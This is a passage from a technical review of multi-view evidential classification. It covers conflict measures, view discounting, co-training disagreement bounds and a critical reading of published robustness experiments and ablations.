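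This behaviour is reasonable for noisy views, because strong noise tends to reduce the evidence. It is unsuitable for misaligned views, which Xu and colleagues say produce highly conflicting opinions with low uncertainty. A user who looks only at the uncertainty mass will miss this conflict, but it is still visible in the class probabilities. In the worked case, averaging gives the two leading classes a probability of 0.467 each, whereas two agreeing views would give one class 0.867.

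Duan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Fuzzy Multi-view Learning for Reliable Classification*, make a related criticism of evidential methods in general: because the uncertainty mass ignores how the evidence is divided, it is often too low for conflicting instances. They replace evidence with fuzzy memberships, numbers from 0 to 1 that express how far an instance belongs to each class and need not add up to one. In the 2026 version of the method, Duan and colleagues calculate the uncertainty of a set of memberships mₖ in two steps:

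- Credibility of class k: cₖ = ½ × (mₖ + 1 − the largest membership of any other class)
- Uncertainty: the average over all classes of H(cₖ), the entropy in bits of a yes-or-no event with probability cₖ

H is 0 when the credibility is 0 or 1, and it reaches its maximum of 1 at a credibility of one half. When two classes have similarly high membership, both credibilities are close to one half, so the uncertainty is high. Duan and colleagues give the example of the membership vector (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), for which the credibilities are (0.85, 0.15, 0.15) and the uncertainty is 0.61. If a second view has (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), the two fuse to (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), and the uncertainty rises to 0.97. If the second view agrees with the first, the uncertainty stays at 0.61. This measure therefore behaves as Xu and colleagues wanted theirs to.

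### Discounting a view

Another remedy, discounting, keeps the evidential framework but weakens suspect opinions before fusion. It multiplies each of a view's beliefs by a reliability between 0 and 1 and adds the belief removed to the uncertainty mass. At a reliability of 0.5, a belief of 0.8 with uncertainty 0.2 becomes a belief of 0.4 with uncertainty 0.6.

Bezirganyan and colleagues derive each view's reliability from its disagreement with the other views. They calculate the conflictive degree for every pair of views, using the same formula as Xu and colleagues' penalty, and discount a view more heavily the more views it conflicts with. Then they average the evidence of all the views at once. If reliability is simplified to one minus the conflictive degree, the worked pair's conflictive degree of 0.512 gives each view a reliability of 0.488 and raises its uncertainty from 0.2 to 0.61.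 The fused uncertainty is also 0.61. Two agreeing views have no conflict, so their uncertainty stays at 0.2.

Lu and colleagues calculate a reliability for each view separately, which they call the degree of trust. For each view, a second network takes the view's features and its classifier's beliefs and learns to predict whether the classifier is right. This network outputs an opinion about trust, and the degree of trust is the belief in "trust" plus half the uncertainty. Dempster's rule then combines the classifiers' opinions after they have been discounted by their degrees of trust.

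They illustrate this with the iceberg story, in which a polar bear joins the captain and the dolphin. The trust values are invented.

| Observer | Belief in "safe" | Belief in "unsafe" | Uncertainty | Degree of trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captain | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Dolphin | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Polar bear | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Without discounting, the fused opinion gives "safe" a belief of 0.68 and "unsafe" 0.31, and Lu and colleagues report its uncertainty as 0.01. Discounting cuts the polar bear's belief in "safe" to 0.19 and the captain's to 0.55, but hardly changes the dolphin's opinion. The fused opinion then gives "unsafe" 0.70 and "safe" 0.22, with an uncertainty of 0.08. (Exact arithmetic gives an uncertainty of 0.002 without discounting and 0.07 with it.) The fused opinion is still more certain than the captain's was before discounting, so this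 method does more to correct the answer than to show that the sources disagreed.

Lu and colleagues prove that discounting maximises the belief in the true class if at least one view is right. In practice, the accuracy of the trust values limits the result. Their trust network processes one view at a time, so a mistaken majority cannot lower the trust in a correct minority, but disagreement also has no influence on the discount. If a depth image is clear but shows the wrong room, nothing in the depth network's input indicates that the view should be discounted, since the classifier has probably identified that room correctly.

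### Two views and three views

Any method that discounts views for disagreeing needs a way to choose which view to discount. With only two views, disagreement is symmetric and there is no third view to compare against, so both get the same score whichever one is at fault. Bezirganyan and colleagues accept this and treat both as unreliable, which raises the uncertainty but leaves the choice of class to the remaining evidence.

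With three views, the one that disagrees with the others can be discounted more heavily. If a third view, D, agrees with A in the worked example, B conflicts with two views, while A and D each conflict with only one. If the simplified discount multiplies the reliabilities from the two pairs, A and D each have a reliability of 0.488, while B's falls to 0.238. The ratio of evidence for A's class to evidence for B's class rises from 2:1 to about 5.4:1. The fused uncertainty is 0.66, although two of the three views agree.

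Duan and colleagues give less weight to views that are uncertain or disagree with the others. A view's conflict, *o*, is the average of one minus the cosine similarity between its class memberships and those of each other view. Cosine similarity is one when two membership vectors point in the same direction and zero when they have no class in common. The weight of a view with uncertainty *u* is proportional to exp[(1 − u)(1 − o)], and the fused memberships are the weighted average of the views' memberships.

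The formula's exponent lies between 0 and 1, so no view can have more than 2.72 times the weight of another. If two of three views are certain of one class and the third is certain of another, their conflicts are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and the outlier's weight falls from 0.33 under equal weighting to 0.23. With six views and one outlier, it falls from 0.167 to 0.082. The class favoured by a clear majority is therefore more likely to be predicted, but a misaligned view keeps some influence.

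With two views, the conflict term can work against the uncertainty term by giving a noisy view more weight when it contradicts a clean one. Suppose the clean view has an uncertainty of 0.1 and the noisy one 0.7. Without conflict, the clean view gets 65% of the weight. At a conflict of 0.8, both exponents shrink towards zero and the clean view's share falls to 53%.

In the iceberg example, only the dolphin is right. With the three observers' beliefs as memberships, Duan and colleagues' conflict score is 0.45 for the captain, 0.35 for the polar bear and 0.79 for the dolphin. A system that gives less weight to views that conflict with the rest would therefore give the dolphin the least weight.

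### Are uncertainties from different views comparable?

Fusion rules that use evidence or uncertainty assume that a unit of evidence means the same in every view. Research on single evidential classifiers gives reasons to doubt this. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) argue that the uncertainty such classifiers produce is relative rather than absolute. A classifier may correctly rank its own inputs from familiar to strange even if its uncertainty values have no fixed meaning.

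*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) applies evidential learning to clicks on search results and cites a proof that the distribution with the lowest loss puts all its probability on a single point. In practice, early stopping and a term that rewards spread-out distributions prevent this collapse, and the paper treats the resulting uncertainty as a useful heuristic. The amount of evidence then depends partly on when training stops, so it is a poor basis for comparing two separately trained classifiers. Shen and colleagues trace the problem to using a single trained model. They propose training an evidential network to imitate a set of models fitted to resampled data, which improves the uncertainty estimates but takes more computation.

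Zhang, Cai Xu (the lead author of the averaging method) and colleagues (2026) examine the consequences for fusion in *Are Independently Estimated View Uncertainties Comparable?* They show that multiplying all of a classifier's evidence by a constant changes its uncertainty but not the relative support for each class. Ordinary training rewards classifiers for being right but does not put their evidence on a common scale. In a small experiment, two networks of different depth produced different amounts of evidence from the same features. On a set of object photographs, views with the same reported uncertainty differed in accuracy.

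Their solution is a router, a network that takes all the views as input and sets the weights for each instance. It uses these weights to combine the evidence from one classifier per view and an additional classifier that receives all the views together. They prove that if the best weights depend on relations between the views, no rule based only on each view's own evidence and uncertainty can match them. The router has the information to learn when disagreement matters, although it does not calculate disagreement explicitly.

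Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 14 datasets against 15 other methods, with five runs each. On eight of the datasets, they also compared expected calibration error, the average gap between a system's confidence and its accuracy. It averaged 18.2% for the router and 26.5% for the best competing method. Averaging their results for the three systems described above gives 32.7% for Liu and colleagues' accumulation, 40.1% for Han and colleagues' version of Dempster's rule and 61.3% for Xu and colleagues' averaging. On handwritten digits, Xu and colleagues' system was 98% accurate but had a calibration error of 65%, so its confidence in its correct answers must have been far too low. The systems also differ in training, so the fusion rules may not explain all of the difference in calibration error.

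Lu and colleagues report that trust discounting outperforms earlier evidential methods, especially where the views' predictions differ widely. But in the same benchmark, which Zhang and colleagues ran on seven datasets, it beat plain Dempster fusion on only two. On a set of land-use images it scored 19.5%, against 61.0% for Dempster fusion. The standard deviation between runs was 8.9 points, which suggests that training was unstable on that dataset. Such instability would not be a fault of the discount formula itself.

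In another comparison, which better isolates the router's effect, Zhang and colleagues kept the classifiers' evidence but replaced the router with weights based on each classifier's own uncertainty, either raw, calibrated on validation data or normalised. Over six datasets, the router was on average 0.91 percentage points more accurate than the best of these alternatives, so most of the system's accuracy does not depend on it.

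The router is also less sensitive to individual instances than its design suggests. A classifier's average weight correlated strongly with its overall accuracy (0.78), but its weight on an instance correlated only weakly with whether it was right on that instance (0.18). The router has mostly learned which views are good in general, but handling a sudden fault in a good view requires recognising when that view is unreliable on a particular instance.

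Zhang and colleagues multiplied each view's features by a random factor between 0.05 and 0.99 at test time. The router had the highest accuracy in nine of ten comparisons. On the land-use images, it scored 64.0% and 65.2% under two sets of factors, while Duan and colleagues' 2025 method scored 45.4% and 42.1%. Without this scaling, the router had scored 80.5% and Duan and colleagues' method 76.6% in the main benchmark, so both lost accuracy, but the router lost less.

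### Declining to answer

Even if uncertainty is meaningful only as a ranking, a system can use it to decide which inputs to leave to a person. *Multi-View Trust Evaluation for Collaborator Selection via Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) tests such a ranking in a system that judges the trustworthiness of potential collaborators from past records. The system's accuracy was 85.7% on all test cases and 99.3% on the 10% of cases with the lowest uncertainty. This suggests that the ranking helps identify errors in general, but it does not show whether uncertainty would also be high when two confident views contradict each other.

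A ranking also needs a cut-off. Liu, Chen and Yue (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-View Classification Reliability with Adaptive Rejection*, show why a fixed one is unsuitable, using a knee scan in which noise had ruined all three views. The accumulation method gave the scan an uncertainty of 0.094, which looks low but is near the top of the dataset's range of 0 to about 0.12.

The method sets the cut-off from data. A tenth of the dataset is held back for calibration, the uncertainty of each instance in it is recorded, and a tolerated rate of false rejections, τ, is chosen. With 199 calibration instances and τ at 0.01, the threshold is the 198th lowest uncertainty. If new inputs resemble the calibration data, the system will wrongly reject about 1% of them. This amounts to a statistical test of whether each input is anomalous, and it works for any distribution of uncertainties. It limits false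 rejections but does not guarantee that the system will catch any particular share of bad inputs.

Liu, Chen and Yue apply the test to each view before fusion. Under their formula, rejecting a view halves its evidence rather than removing it, and the system then adds up the evidence of all the views. A stricter filter could use the same test but keep only, for example, 5% of a suspect view's evidence. They design the system to decline to answer only if every view fails the test. Two confident views that contradict each other would both pass.

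On undamaged test data, rejection raised accuracy by at most two percentage points on any of six datasets. When Liu, Chen and Yue added strong noise to one view of every test instance, the version with rejection was more accurate on all six. On handwritten digits, the benefit grew with moderate noise but shrank at higher levels. They explain that uncertainty reaches a ceiling, after which more noise doesn't make a view seem less reliable.

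One of their results is hard to reconcile with the method. By their definition, if the calibration set is too small for the chosen τ, the threshold becomes infinite and the system rejects nothing. A τ of 0.001 requires at least 999 instances. A tenth of the 2,000 handwritten digits is 200, yet they report better accuracy on this dataset at 0.001 than at 0.01. Either the implementation departs from the definition, or the improvement did not come from rejecting views.

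The calibration procedure would work equally well with a disagreement score, which could catch the confident contradictions that an uncertainty threshold misses. If the threshold were set at 0.6 because 99% of normal instances had a conflictive degree below that, the pair in the worked example, at 0.512, would not be flagged. If a training penalty lowered the threshold to 0.3, a pair at 0.512 would be flagged, unless the penalty had also reduced the faulty input's conflictive degree to below 0.3.

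## What theory says disagreement reveals

Penalties and alarms both rely on the assumption that disagreement is related to error. The theoretical support for this assumption comes from co-training, which learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, considered how to recognise the home pages of university teachers. Each page has two views: its own text and the text of the links that point to it. A link that reads "my advisor" suggests a teacher's page, so a classifier that uses only link text can provide tentative labels for one that uses only page text.

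Blum and Mitchell assume that each view is sufficient to determine the class, so a learner can rule out any pair of classifiers that disagrees on even one unlabelled example. Examples with the same value in either view must belong to the same class, which links unlabelled examples into groups. Suppose each view has N possible values, half of them positive, and every pairing of values from the same class is equally likely. A learner that memorises labels from one view needs on the order of N labelled examples. With two views, on the order of N log N unlabelled examples are enough to link all the values into two groups, and the learner then needs only one label per group.

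This fails if the two views are identical, because any classifier then agrees with its own copy. Blum and Mitchell therefore also assume that the views are independent given the class, so among teachers' pages, for example, the words on a page don't help predict the words in its links. Under this assumption, only four pairs of classifiers agree on every example: the correct pair, the same pair with both answers reversed, and the two pairs that give every example the same answer. A weak initial hint is then enough to find the correct pair. Blum and Mitchell remark that such a strong result shows why the assumption is "not really so plausible after all".

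### Two classifiers with independent errors

The link between disagreement and error is easiest to see with two classes. Suppose classifiers A and B are wrong with probabilities e₁ and e₂, and their errors are independent. They disagree exactly when one is wrong and the other is right:

- P(disagreement) = e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁) = e₁ + e₂(1 − 2e₁)

If e₁ is below one half, the last term cannot be negative, so the disagreement rate is at least e₁. Likewise, if e₂ is below one half, the disagreement rate is at least e₂. Counting disagreements on unlabelled data therefore gives an upper limit on both error rates.

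If A and B have error rates of 0.1 and 0.3, only A is wrong on 7% of instances and only B on 27%, so they disagree on 34%. A is wrong in 0.07/0.34 = 21% of these disagreements. They agree on the remaining 66% of instances, and 0.03/0.66 = 4.5% of those shared answers are errors that a disagreement check cannot find.

The disagreement rate alone does not determine the two error rates. A and B would also disagree 34% of the time if A were perfect and B were wrong 34% of the time, or if both were wrong 21.7% of the time. Error rates of 90% and 70% give the same disagreement rate, so the designer needs some other reason to believe that the classifiers are better than chance.

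Adding a third classifier makes it possible to calculate each classifier's error rate without labels, provided that all three have independent errors and are better than chance. For each pair, 1 − 2D = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂), where D is the pair's disagreement rate and e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates. If classifiers A, B and C have error rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, the disagreement rates are 34% for A and B, 26% for A and C, and 38% for B and C. The corresponding values of 1 − 2D are 0.32, 0.48 and 0.24. A's error rate, e, can then be recovered from (1 − 2e)² = 0.32 × 0.48 / 0.24 = 0.64, which gives e = 0.1.

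These are averages over many instances. On a single instance, disagreement shows only that at least one classifier is wrong about the common label. The method in *Active Learning with Multiple Views* (Muslea, Minton and Knoblock, 2006) uses this fact. It finds unlabelled examples on which the views disagree, has a person label one, and retrains. The label is certain to correct at least one classifier, but only the label reveals which. When a view is misaligned, both classifiers may be right about their own inputs, so even this correction needs care.

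### The published bound

In 2001, Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester, in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, proved a more general result. It covers any number of classes, and it lets error rates differ between classes and classifiers abstain. It requires the views to be independent given the class. For each class i, let dᵢ be the share of instances on which A contradicts B, among those that B assigns to class i and on which A has an opinion. If s is an allowance for sampling error, then with high probability:

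- Error of A on class i ≤ (dᵢ + s) / (1 − 2dᵢ − 2s)

The denominator must be positive for every class, so whichever class B predicts, the classifiers must agree more often than not, by a margin. This excludes constant classifiers, because they never predict some of the classes. It does not exclude classifiers whose answers are reversed, because the theorem identifies the classes only up to a renaming. A small number of labels is needed to determine which class is which.

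The published bound is considerably looser than the two-class formula. Even with unlimited data, a disagreement of 10% limits the error to 12.5%, and one of 20% limits it to 33%. When disagreement is one third or more, the bound is at least 100% and so doesn't limit the error at all. In the example with error rates of 0.1 and 0.3, the bound is 0.34/0.32, or 106%, if both classes are equally common and equally difficult.

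Later papers sometimes drop these conditions. *Semi-Supervised Multi-Sensor Classification via Consensus-based Multi-View Maximum Entropy Discrimination* (Xie, Nasrabadi and Hero, 2015) cites the theorem as showing that the disagreement rate limits each classifier's error rate, and concludes that minimising disagreement will produce accurate classifiers. It does not mention independence, the denominator or the renaming.

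The sampling allowance s grows with the number of bits needed to describe the two classifiers, because the guarantee covers every pair that training might have selected. For two neural networks with a million 8-bit parameters each, reducing s to 0.05 would take more than two billion unlabelled instances per predicted class. A designer can avoid this by measuring disagreement on fresh unlabelled data after training. The allowance then no longer depends on description length, and with two classes and 95% confidence, 1,000 instances per predicted class give an s of about 0.047. The theorem is therefore more useful for checking two finished classifiers than for justifying the penalty used to train them.

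A classifier can reduce the conflictive degree to zero by producing no evidence. Dasgupta and colleagues' bound on total error instead treats each abstention as a random guess, so with three classes an abstention counts as two thirds of an error. Abstaining to avoid disagreement therefore helps a classifier only if it would otherwise do worse than guessing.

### When errors coincide

Independence is the assumption that matters most. The table holds the error rates at 0.1 and 0.3 and varies only how often both classifiers are wrong at once.

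| Both wrong | Disagreement | A wrong when they disagree | Both wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 25% | 0% |
| 3% (independent) | 34% | 21% | 4.5% |
| 6% | 28% | 14% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 20% | 0% | 12.5% |

Disagreement halves from the top of the table to the bottom although neither classifier improves, and agreement becomes less trustworthy. In the last two rows, the disagreement rate is below B's 30% error rate, so the upper limit no longer holds.

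The bound does not require exact independence. Muslea and colleagues report that Abney extended it in 2002 to weakly dependent views, though without an intuitive account of what weak dependence means in practice. For two classes, algebra shows that the disagreement rate is at least B's error rate as long as B is wrong on no more than half of the instances that A gets wrong.

Weather can make errors coincide because it affects several sensors at once. Suppose a camera classifier and a lidar classifier are each wrong 5% of the time in clear weather and 40% of the time in fog, with independent errors within each condition, and that fog is present 10% of the time. Each has an overall error rate of 8.5%, and they disagree on 13.4% of instances, so the disagreement rate is still an upper limit on each classifier's error rate. But when they agree, they are wrong 2.1% of the time, compared with 0.9%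 if their errors were independent overall. In fog, 31% of their shared answers are wrong. A user who relied on the average error rate would trust agreement too much in conditions that degrade both sensors.

Shared pretraining can have a similar effect. If an image classifier and a text classifier both start from a model trained on captioned photographs, both may have learned to associate snow with wolves. A photograph of a dog in the snow, with a caption that mentions the snow, can then mislead them in the same way.

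This happens only because snow appears in both views. If the views were independent given the class, any two fixed classifiers that each see one view would make independent errors within each class, however they were trained. This includes classifiers trained with a disagreement penalty, which the theorem of Dasgupta and colleagues also covers. On new data, the penalty can make errors coincide only if the classifiers rely on something that the views share besides the class.

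Real views usually share a lot of information besides the class, and a disagreement penalty rewards classifiers for using it. A camera and a lidar can both detect rain, for example, so two classifiers that output "vehicle" whenever it rains and "pedestrian" whenever it is dry would never disagree. Training on labels prevents a solution this crude, but both classifiers may still rely on the rain when an object is ambiguous, and their remaining errors will then coincide. In the extreme case, B learns to reproduce all of A's answers. B's error rate falls from 30% to 10%, but disagreement falls to zero and can no longer serve as an alarm. Of the answers the two classifiers agree on, 10% are now wrong, up from 4.5%.

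An adversary can choose when errors coincide. Suppose B is wrong on 10% of instances and an attacker controls only A's input. If the attacker knows which instances B gets wrong and makes A repeat only those mistakes, the system is wrong on all of them, with no disagreement to reveal it. An attacker who ignores B and makes A wrong 90% of the time also breaks the upper limit, because with two classes and independent errors the disagreement rate would be 82%. However, disagreement that high is a strong warning.

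### Insufficient views and unfamiliar data

If a view is not sufficient to determine the class, even the best classifiers may disagree. Muslea and colleagues call a view weak if it supports only a more general or more specific concept than the one wanted. The colour-blind observer's "red or green" is a more general concept. With a weak view, Blum and Mitchell's argument would rule out the best pair of classifiers along with the bad ones. The theorem of Dasgupta and colleagues does not assume sufficiency, so it still holds, but disagreement stays high and the bound is not very informative.

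*Co-Training and Expansion* (Balcan, Blum and Yang, 2004) describes the earlier assumptions as unlikely to hold in practice and replaces independence with a much weaker condition. For any sets of examples on which the two classifiers are confident, there must be enough examples on which only one is confident, so that it can teach the other. The views may otherwise depend strongly on each other. In one of the paper's examples, each cluster of inputs in one view occurs with only three clusters in the other.

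In exchange, Balcan and colleagues assume that a classifier is never confident and wrong. An overconfident neural network violates this assumption, and so does a classifier whose view is misaligned. They also estimate that if the views conflict on a small share of examples, the share of wrong labels grows slowly until the classifiers have covered most of the positive class, then rises quickly. Their analysis concerns classifiers that label examples for each other rather than a loss term, but it illustrates how a few conflicting examples can do disproportionate damage when training treats agreement as truth.

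All these results also assume that the unlabelled data come from the same distribution as the data the system will be used on. In the fog example, the two classifiers disagree on 9.5% of instances in clear weather. That figure limits their error in clear weather but not in fog, where the error rate is 40%. On foggy data they disagree on 48% of instances, and the two-class limit holds again because the errors are independent within fog. Measuring disagreement on recent inputs can therefore reveal a change in conditions that disagreement on the training data would miss, as long as the change leaves each classifier better than chance and does not make their errors coincide.

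The theorems explain how agreement can help a learner find accurate classifiers for ordinary data. None of them bounds a system's accuracy after one of its views has been corrupted, so any claim that a penalty makes a system robust to such corruption needs a separate argument or an experiment.

### How much a penalty can cost

A useful theory of disagreement penalties also has to explain when a penalty excludes good classifiers. In 2008, Sridharan and Kakade, in *An Information Theoretic Framework for Multi-view Learning*, gave such an account without assuming that the views are independent given the class. They assume that the views are nearly redundant:

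- I(Y; X₂ | X₁) ≤ ε and I(Y; X₁ | X₂) ≤ ε

Here Y is the class, X₁ and X₂ are the views, and I is conditional mutual information, which measures how much one view adds to what the other reveals about the class. Neither view has to predict the class accurately. Two blurred photographs that contain the same information about an object satisfy the condition with ε = 0, even if nobody could identify the object from either.

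Under this condition, the best predictors for the two views perform almost equally well. Sridharan and Kakade need a further condition to conclude that they also make similar predictions, which is that any predictor with nearly the lowest possible loss must be close to the best one. Squared loss satisfies this condition, but in classification it can fail when labels are noisy. If the labels are coin flips, every classifier is wrong half the time, so two equally good classifiers can disagree on every example. The case for discarding classifiers that disagree gets weaker as the labels get noisier.

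When both conditions hold, a learner can consider only pairs of predictors that agree closely. This leaves fewer candidates, so it needs fewer labelled examples to choose among them. For a loss between 0 and 1, the restriction raises the average loss by at most √ε, apart from any loss due to the limits of the chosen type of classifier. The square root makes this guarantee weak unless the views are very nearly redundant. If ε is 0.01 nats, about 1.4% of the information in an evenly split two-class label, the bound allows an increase of 0.1, or ten percentage points of error. The actual increase may be much smaller than this worst case.

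The appropriate penalty weight is proportional to 1/√ε, so reducing the information unique to each view by a factor of 100 justifies a weight ten times as large, and perfectly redundant views justify an unlimited one. Designers rarely know ε, and the papers that add penalties to evidential classifiers do not estimate it.

Experiments by Xie and colleagues fit the idea that agreement mainly reduces the number of labels needed. They penalised disagreement on unlabelled data and combined the views into one prediction. On web pages with only 15 labelled examples, their method was 91.7% accurate, compared with about 77% for a classifier trained on either view alone and 79.0% for an older method that also penalises disagreement. With more labels, all the methods, including the single-view classifiers, did about equally well. The comparison with single views mixes the effect of the penalty with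 that of fusion, but it suggests that agreement helps less when labels are plentiful. Xu, Liu and Wang and their respective colleagues train with a label for every instance, so this argument gives their penalties less support.

Redundancy is also useful without a penalty. If a lidar captures nearly everything the camera reveals about the class, it can take over when the camera fails. Sridharan and Kakade's assumption then no longer holds, because the lidar adds a great deal to what the damaged camera provides. Training with a penalty on clean data treats that contribution as negligible.

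### Consensus and complementarity

Researchers often cite two principles of multi-view learning together, consensus (classifiers for different views should agree) and complementarity (views are valuable for the information they do not share). Xie and colleagues invoke both. They expect several sensors to outperform one because the sensors contain complementary information, and they train their classifiers to agree.

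In *Supervised Multi-Modal Fission Learning*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024) object that methods which extract only what all modalities share ignore modality-specific information that may help with prediction. Their model separates the information into components shared by all modalities, components shared by some and components unique to one. It uses all of these, drawn from two types of brain scan and genetic data, to predict which people with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's disease. Because the model makes a single prediction and has no modality-specific classifiers that could disagree, it offers an alternative to forcing agreement between predictions but does not test a disagreement penalty.

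The two principles conflict most clearly over errors. Suppose three classifiers choose between two classes, each with an error rate of 20%, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong, which happens 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4% of the time. Each pair disagrees on 32% of instances, and the vote is more accurate than any single classifier because their errors fall on different instances. If a penalty made the three classifiers identical, voting would no longer help, and each would have to reduce its error rate from 20% to 10.4% to match the vote without the penalty.

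Weaker penalties involve the same trade-off. They improve the fused prediction if they correct individual errors faster than they make the remaining errors coincide. Removing disagreement may do little harm when the views are almost redundant. But when each view contains information that the others lack, or when the class depends on a combination of views, the best modality-specific classifiers will sometimes disagree. Forcing them to agree can then discard the information that made the additional view useful.

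## Experiments with corrupted and mismatched views

Researchers test robustness by damaging views and measuring how much accuracy the system loses. They usually train on clean data and damage only the test set. To imitate a faulty sensor, they add Gaussian noise to a view's features. To imitate a misaligned view, they replace one view of an instance with content from another class and keep the original label.

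With only two views, this way of labelling limits accuracy because disagreement between them does not show which one is misaligned. If the experimenter chooses the misaligned view at random, even two perfect classifiers together give the expected answer only about half the time.

### Results on six datasets

Xu and colleagues used conflicting test sets that contain both noisy and misaligned views, and ran each method ten times. The table gives the mean accuracy in percent on the normal test set and then on the conflicting one, for their method and the two most similar methods. Liu and colleagues' method also uses a disagreement penalty in training. Han and colleagues' method has no such penalty and combines opinions with Dempster's rule.

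| Dataset | Views | Xu and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 6 | 99.40 → 94.40 | 99.25 → 93.05 | 98.51 → 92.76 |
| CUB (birds) | 2 | 98.50 → 76.50 | 95.43 → 74.43 | 90.57 → 73.37 |
| HMDB (human actions) | 2 | 90.84 → 70.84 | 88.20 → 67.62 | 65.17 → 47.17 |
| Scene15 (places) | 3 | 76.19 → 56.97 | 75.57 → 48.42 | 67.71 → 42.27 |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 2 | 95.36 → 92.36 | 94.63 → 90.63 | 92.80 → 90.16 |
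| PIE (faces) | 3 | 94.71 → 84.00 | 92.33 → 68.16 | 91.85 → 61.65 |

Xu and colleagues' method came first on every normal and conflicting set. Liu's came second on all six conflicting sets, trailing by 15.8 points on PIE, 8.6 on Scene15 and at most 3.2 on the others. Xu and colleagues report the first two leads as 23% and 18%, which are relative improvements. PIE and Scene15 are the two datasets with three views. The two-view datasets have no majority to rely on, and all three methods are already close to the maximum on the digits.

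These results do not isolate the effect of the penalty, because the best rival to Xu's method, Liu's, has one too. The penalised methods also do not consistently lose less accuracy than Han's, which has no penalty. Averaged over the six datasets, accuracy falls by 13.3 points for Xu's method, 17.2 for Liu's and 16.5 for Han's. On HMDB, both penalised methods are at least 23 points more accurate than Han's on normal data, but damage reduces their accuracy by 20.0 and 20.6 points, compared with 18.0 for Han's. Damage therefore leaves their lead on HMDB, which comes from higher accuracy on normal data, roughly unchanged.

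Xu and colleagues credit their penalty with the gains on normal data and their fusion rule with those on conflicting data. The second explanation is incomplete. Their rule and Liu's choose the same class when given the same evidence, so the difference in results must come from training, which differs in several ways. Only Xu's loss trains each view's classifier separately on the labels, and the two papers also use different classification losses and measures of disagreement. The separate training is a plausible cause of the lead on three-view data, because two intact views can outvote a bad one only if each can be classified well by itself, but no experiment in either paper tests this.

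The comparison on normal data has another weakness. On four of the five datasets the two papers share, Xu's figures for Liu's method, including standard deviations, match those Liu and colleagues published two years earlier to the second decimal. Xu and colleagues probably copied them. This is common practice, but differences in data splits or preprocessing could then account for part of the gap between the methods. The four datasets include HMDB, where Xu and colleagues give the 2.64-point gain as their example of the penalty's benefit.

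The standard deviations do not show how much of a difference is due to chance. PIE has 680 instances. Even if all were test data, one instance would change the accuracy by 0.15 points, so the standard deviation over ten runs must be either zero or at least 0.04. But the paper gives 0.02 for its own method on normal data. Some entries may be fractions rather than percentage points, in which case 0.02 would mean two points.

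The paper also doesn't report what share of the test instances was damaged, but the results imply a lower limit. On PIE, the accuracy of an older method that merges the features of all views fell from 81.96% to 26.89%. If this method did as well as before on the undamaged instances, at least 67% of the instances must have been damaged, even if it got all of those wrong. On the damaged instances, Xu's method was therefore between 79% and 84% accurate and Liu's between 56% and 68%. The gap between the two methods on PIE is unlikely to be due to chance, though its cause is uncertain.

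### The search for an ablation

An ablation removes one component of a system and leaves the rest unchanged. To measure the penalty's effect on robustness, one would train two systems with the same fusion rule, one with the penalty and one without, and test both on damaged views. None of the evidential papers discussed here reports such a comparison.

Xu and colleagues write that an ablation study confirms the penalty's benefit on normal data, but the article doesn't include the results. Readers therefore can't compare the size of the benefit with the standard deviations, even on normal data. The article also doesn't report accuracy on conflicting data when the penalty is removed.

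Liu and colleagues measured accuracy only on clean data, where their method beat the other five on all six datasets. Their ablations are in technical appendices and, according to the article, cover the fusion strategy and related parameters. For the noise tests in the article, they measured uncertainty instead of accuracy. With noise in half of the test instances, the fused prediction was less uncertain than the most certain single view on every dataset. On the digits, for example, the average uncertainty was 0.26 after fusion and 0.43 for the most certain single view. They take this as a sign of reliability, but adding evidence always lowers the uncertainty mass, so fusion would have lowered it even if the extra views had been worthless.

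An ablation by Huang and colleagues isolates only the effect of the fusion rule on damaged data. They compared simple averaging of the evidence with averaging after a learned discount for each view, on five datasets in which some views were also missing. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the discount added. The standard deviations of the underlying accuracies are between 0 and 3 points.

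| Dataset | Noisy views, none missing | Noisy views, half missing | Misaligned views, none missing | Misaligned views, half missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YaleB (faces) | 0.0 | 4.6 | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| ROSMAP (Alzheimer's disease) | 5.7 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.5 | 8.3 | 0.3 | 6.5 |
| BRCA (breast cancer subtypes) | 1.1 | 15.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Scene15 | 0.9 | 7.9 | 3.9 | 6.0 |

The discount helps most when half of the views are missing and the system has to fill them in with class averages. Its effect on noisy views is less impressive than it looks, because Huang and colleagues created the noise by adding three worthless views to each dataset, consisting of zeros, ones and random numbers. The learned discount is a single number per view, the same for every instance, so the system can learn to ignore a view that is always useless but cannot adjust the discount when a good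 sensor fails on one instance. Still, the table shows that changing the fusion rule, without any disagreement penalty, can produce gains as large as those in Xu's comparison.

Experiments with later evidential methods do not isolate the effect of penalising conflict either. *Generalized Trusted Multi-view Classification Framework with Hierarchical Opinion Aggregation* (2024) penalises conflict at two levels, between the shared and the specific information within a view and then between views. Each level also has its own classification loss and fusion step, so removing a whole level does not show what the conflict term contributed. The ablation in *Trusted Unified Feature-Neighborhood Dynamics for Multi-View Classification* (2024) again concerns fusion. It compares ways of combining evidence, such as summation, a weighted average and a learned attention mechanism, on both normal and conflicting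 data.

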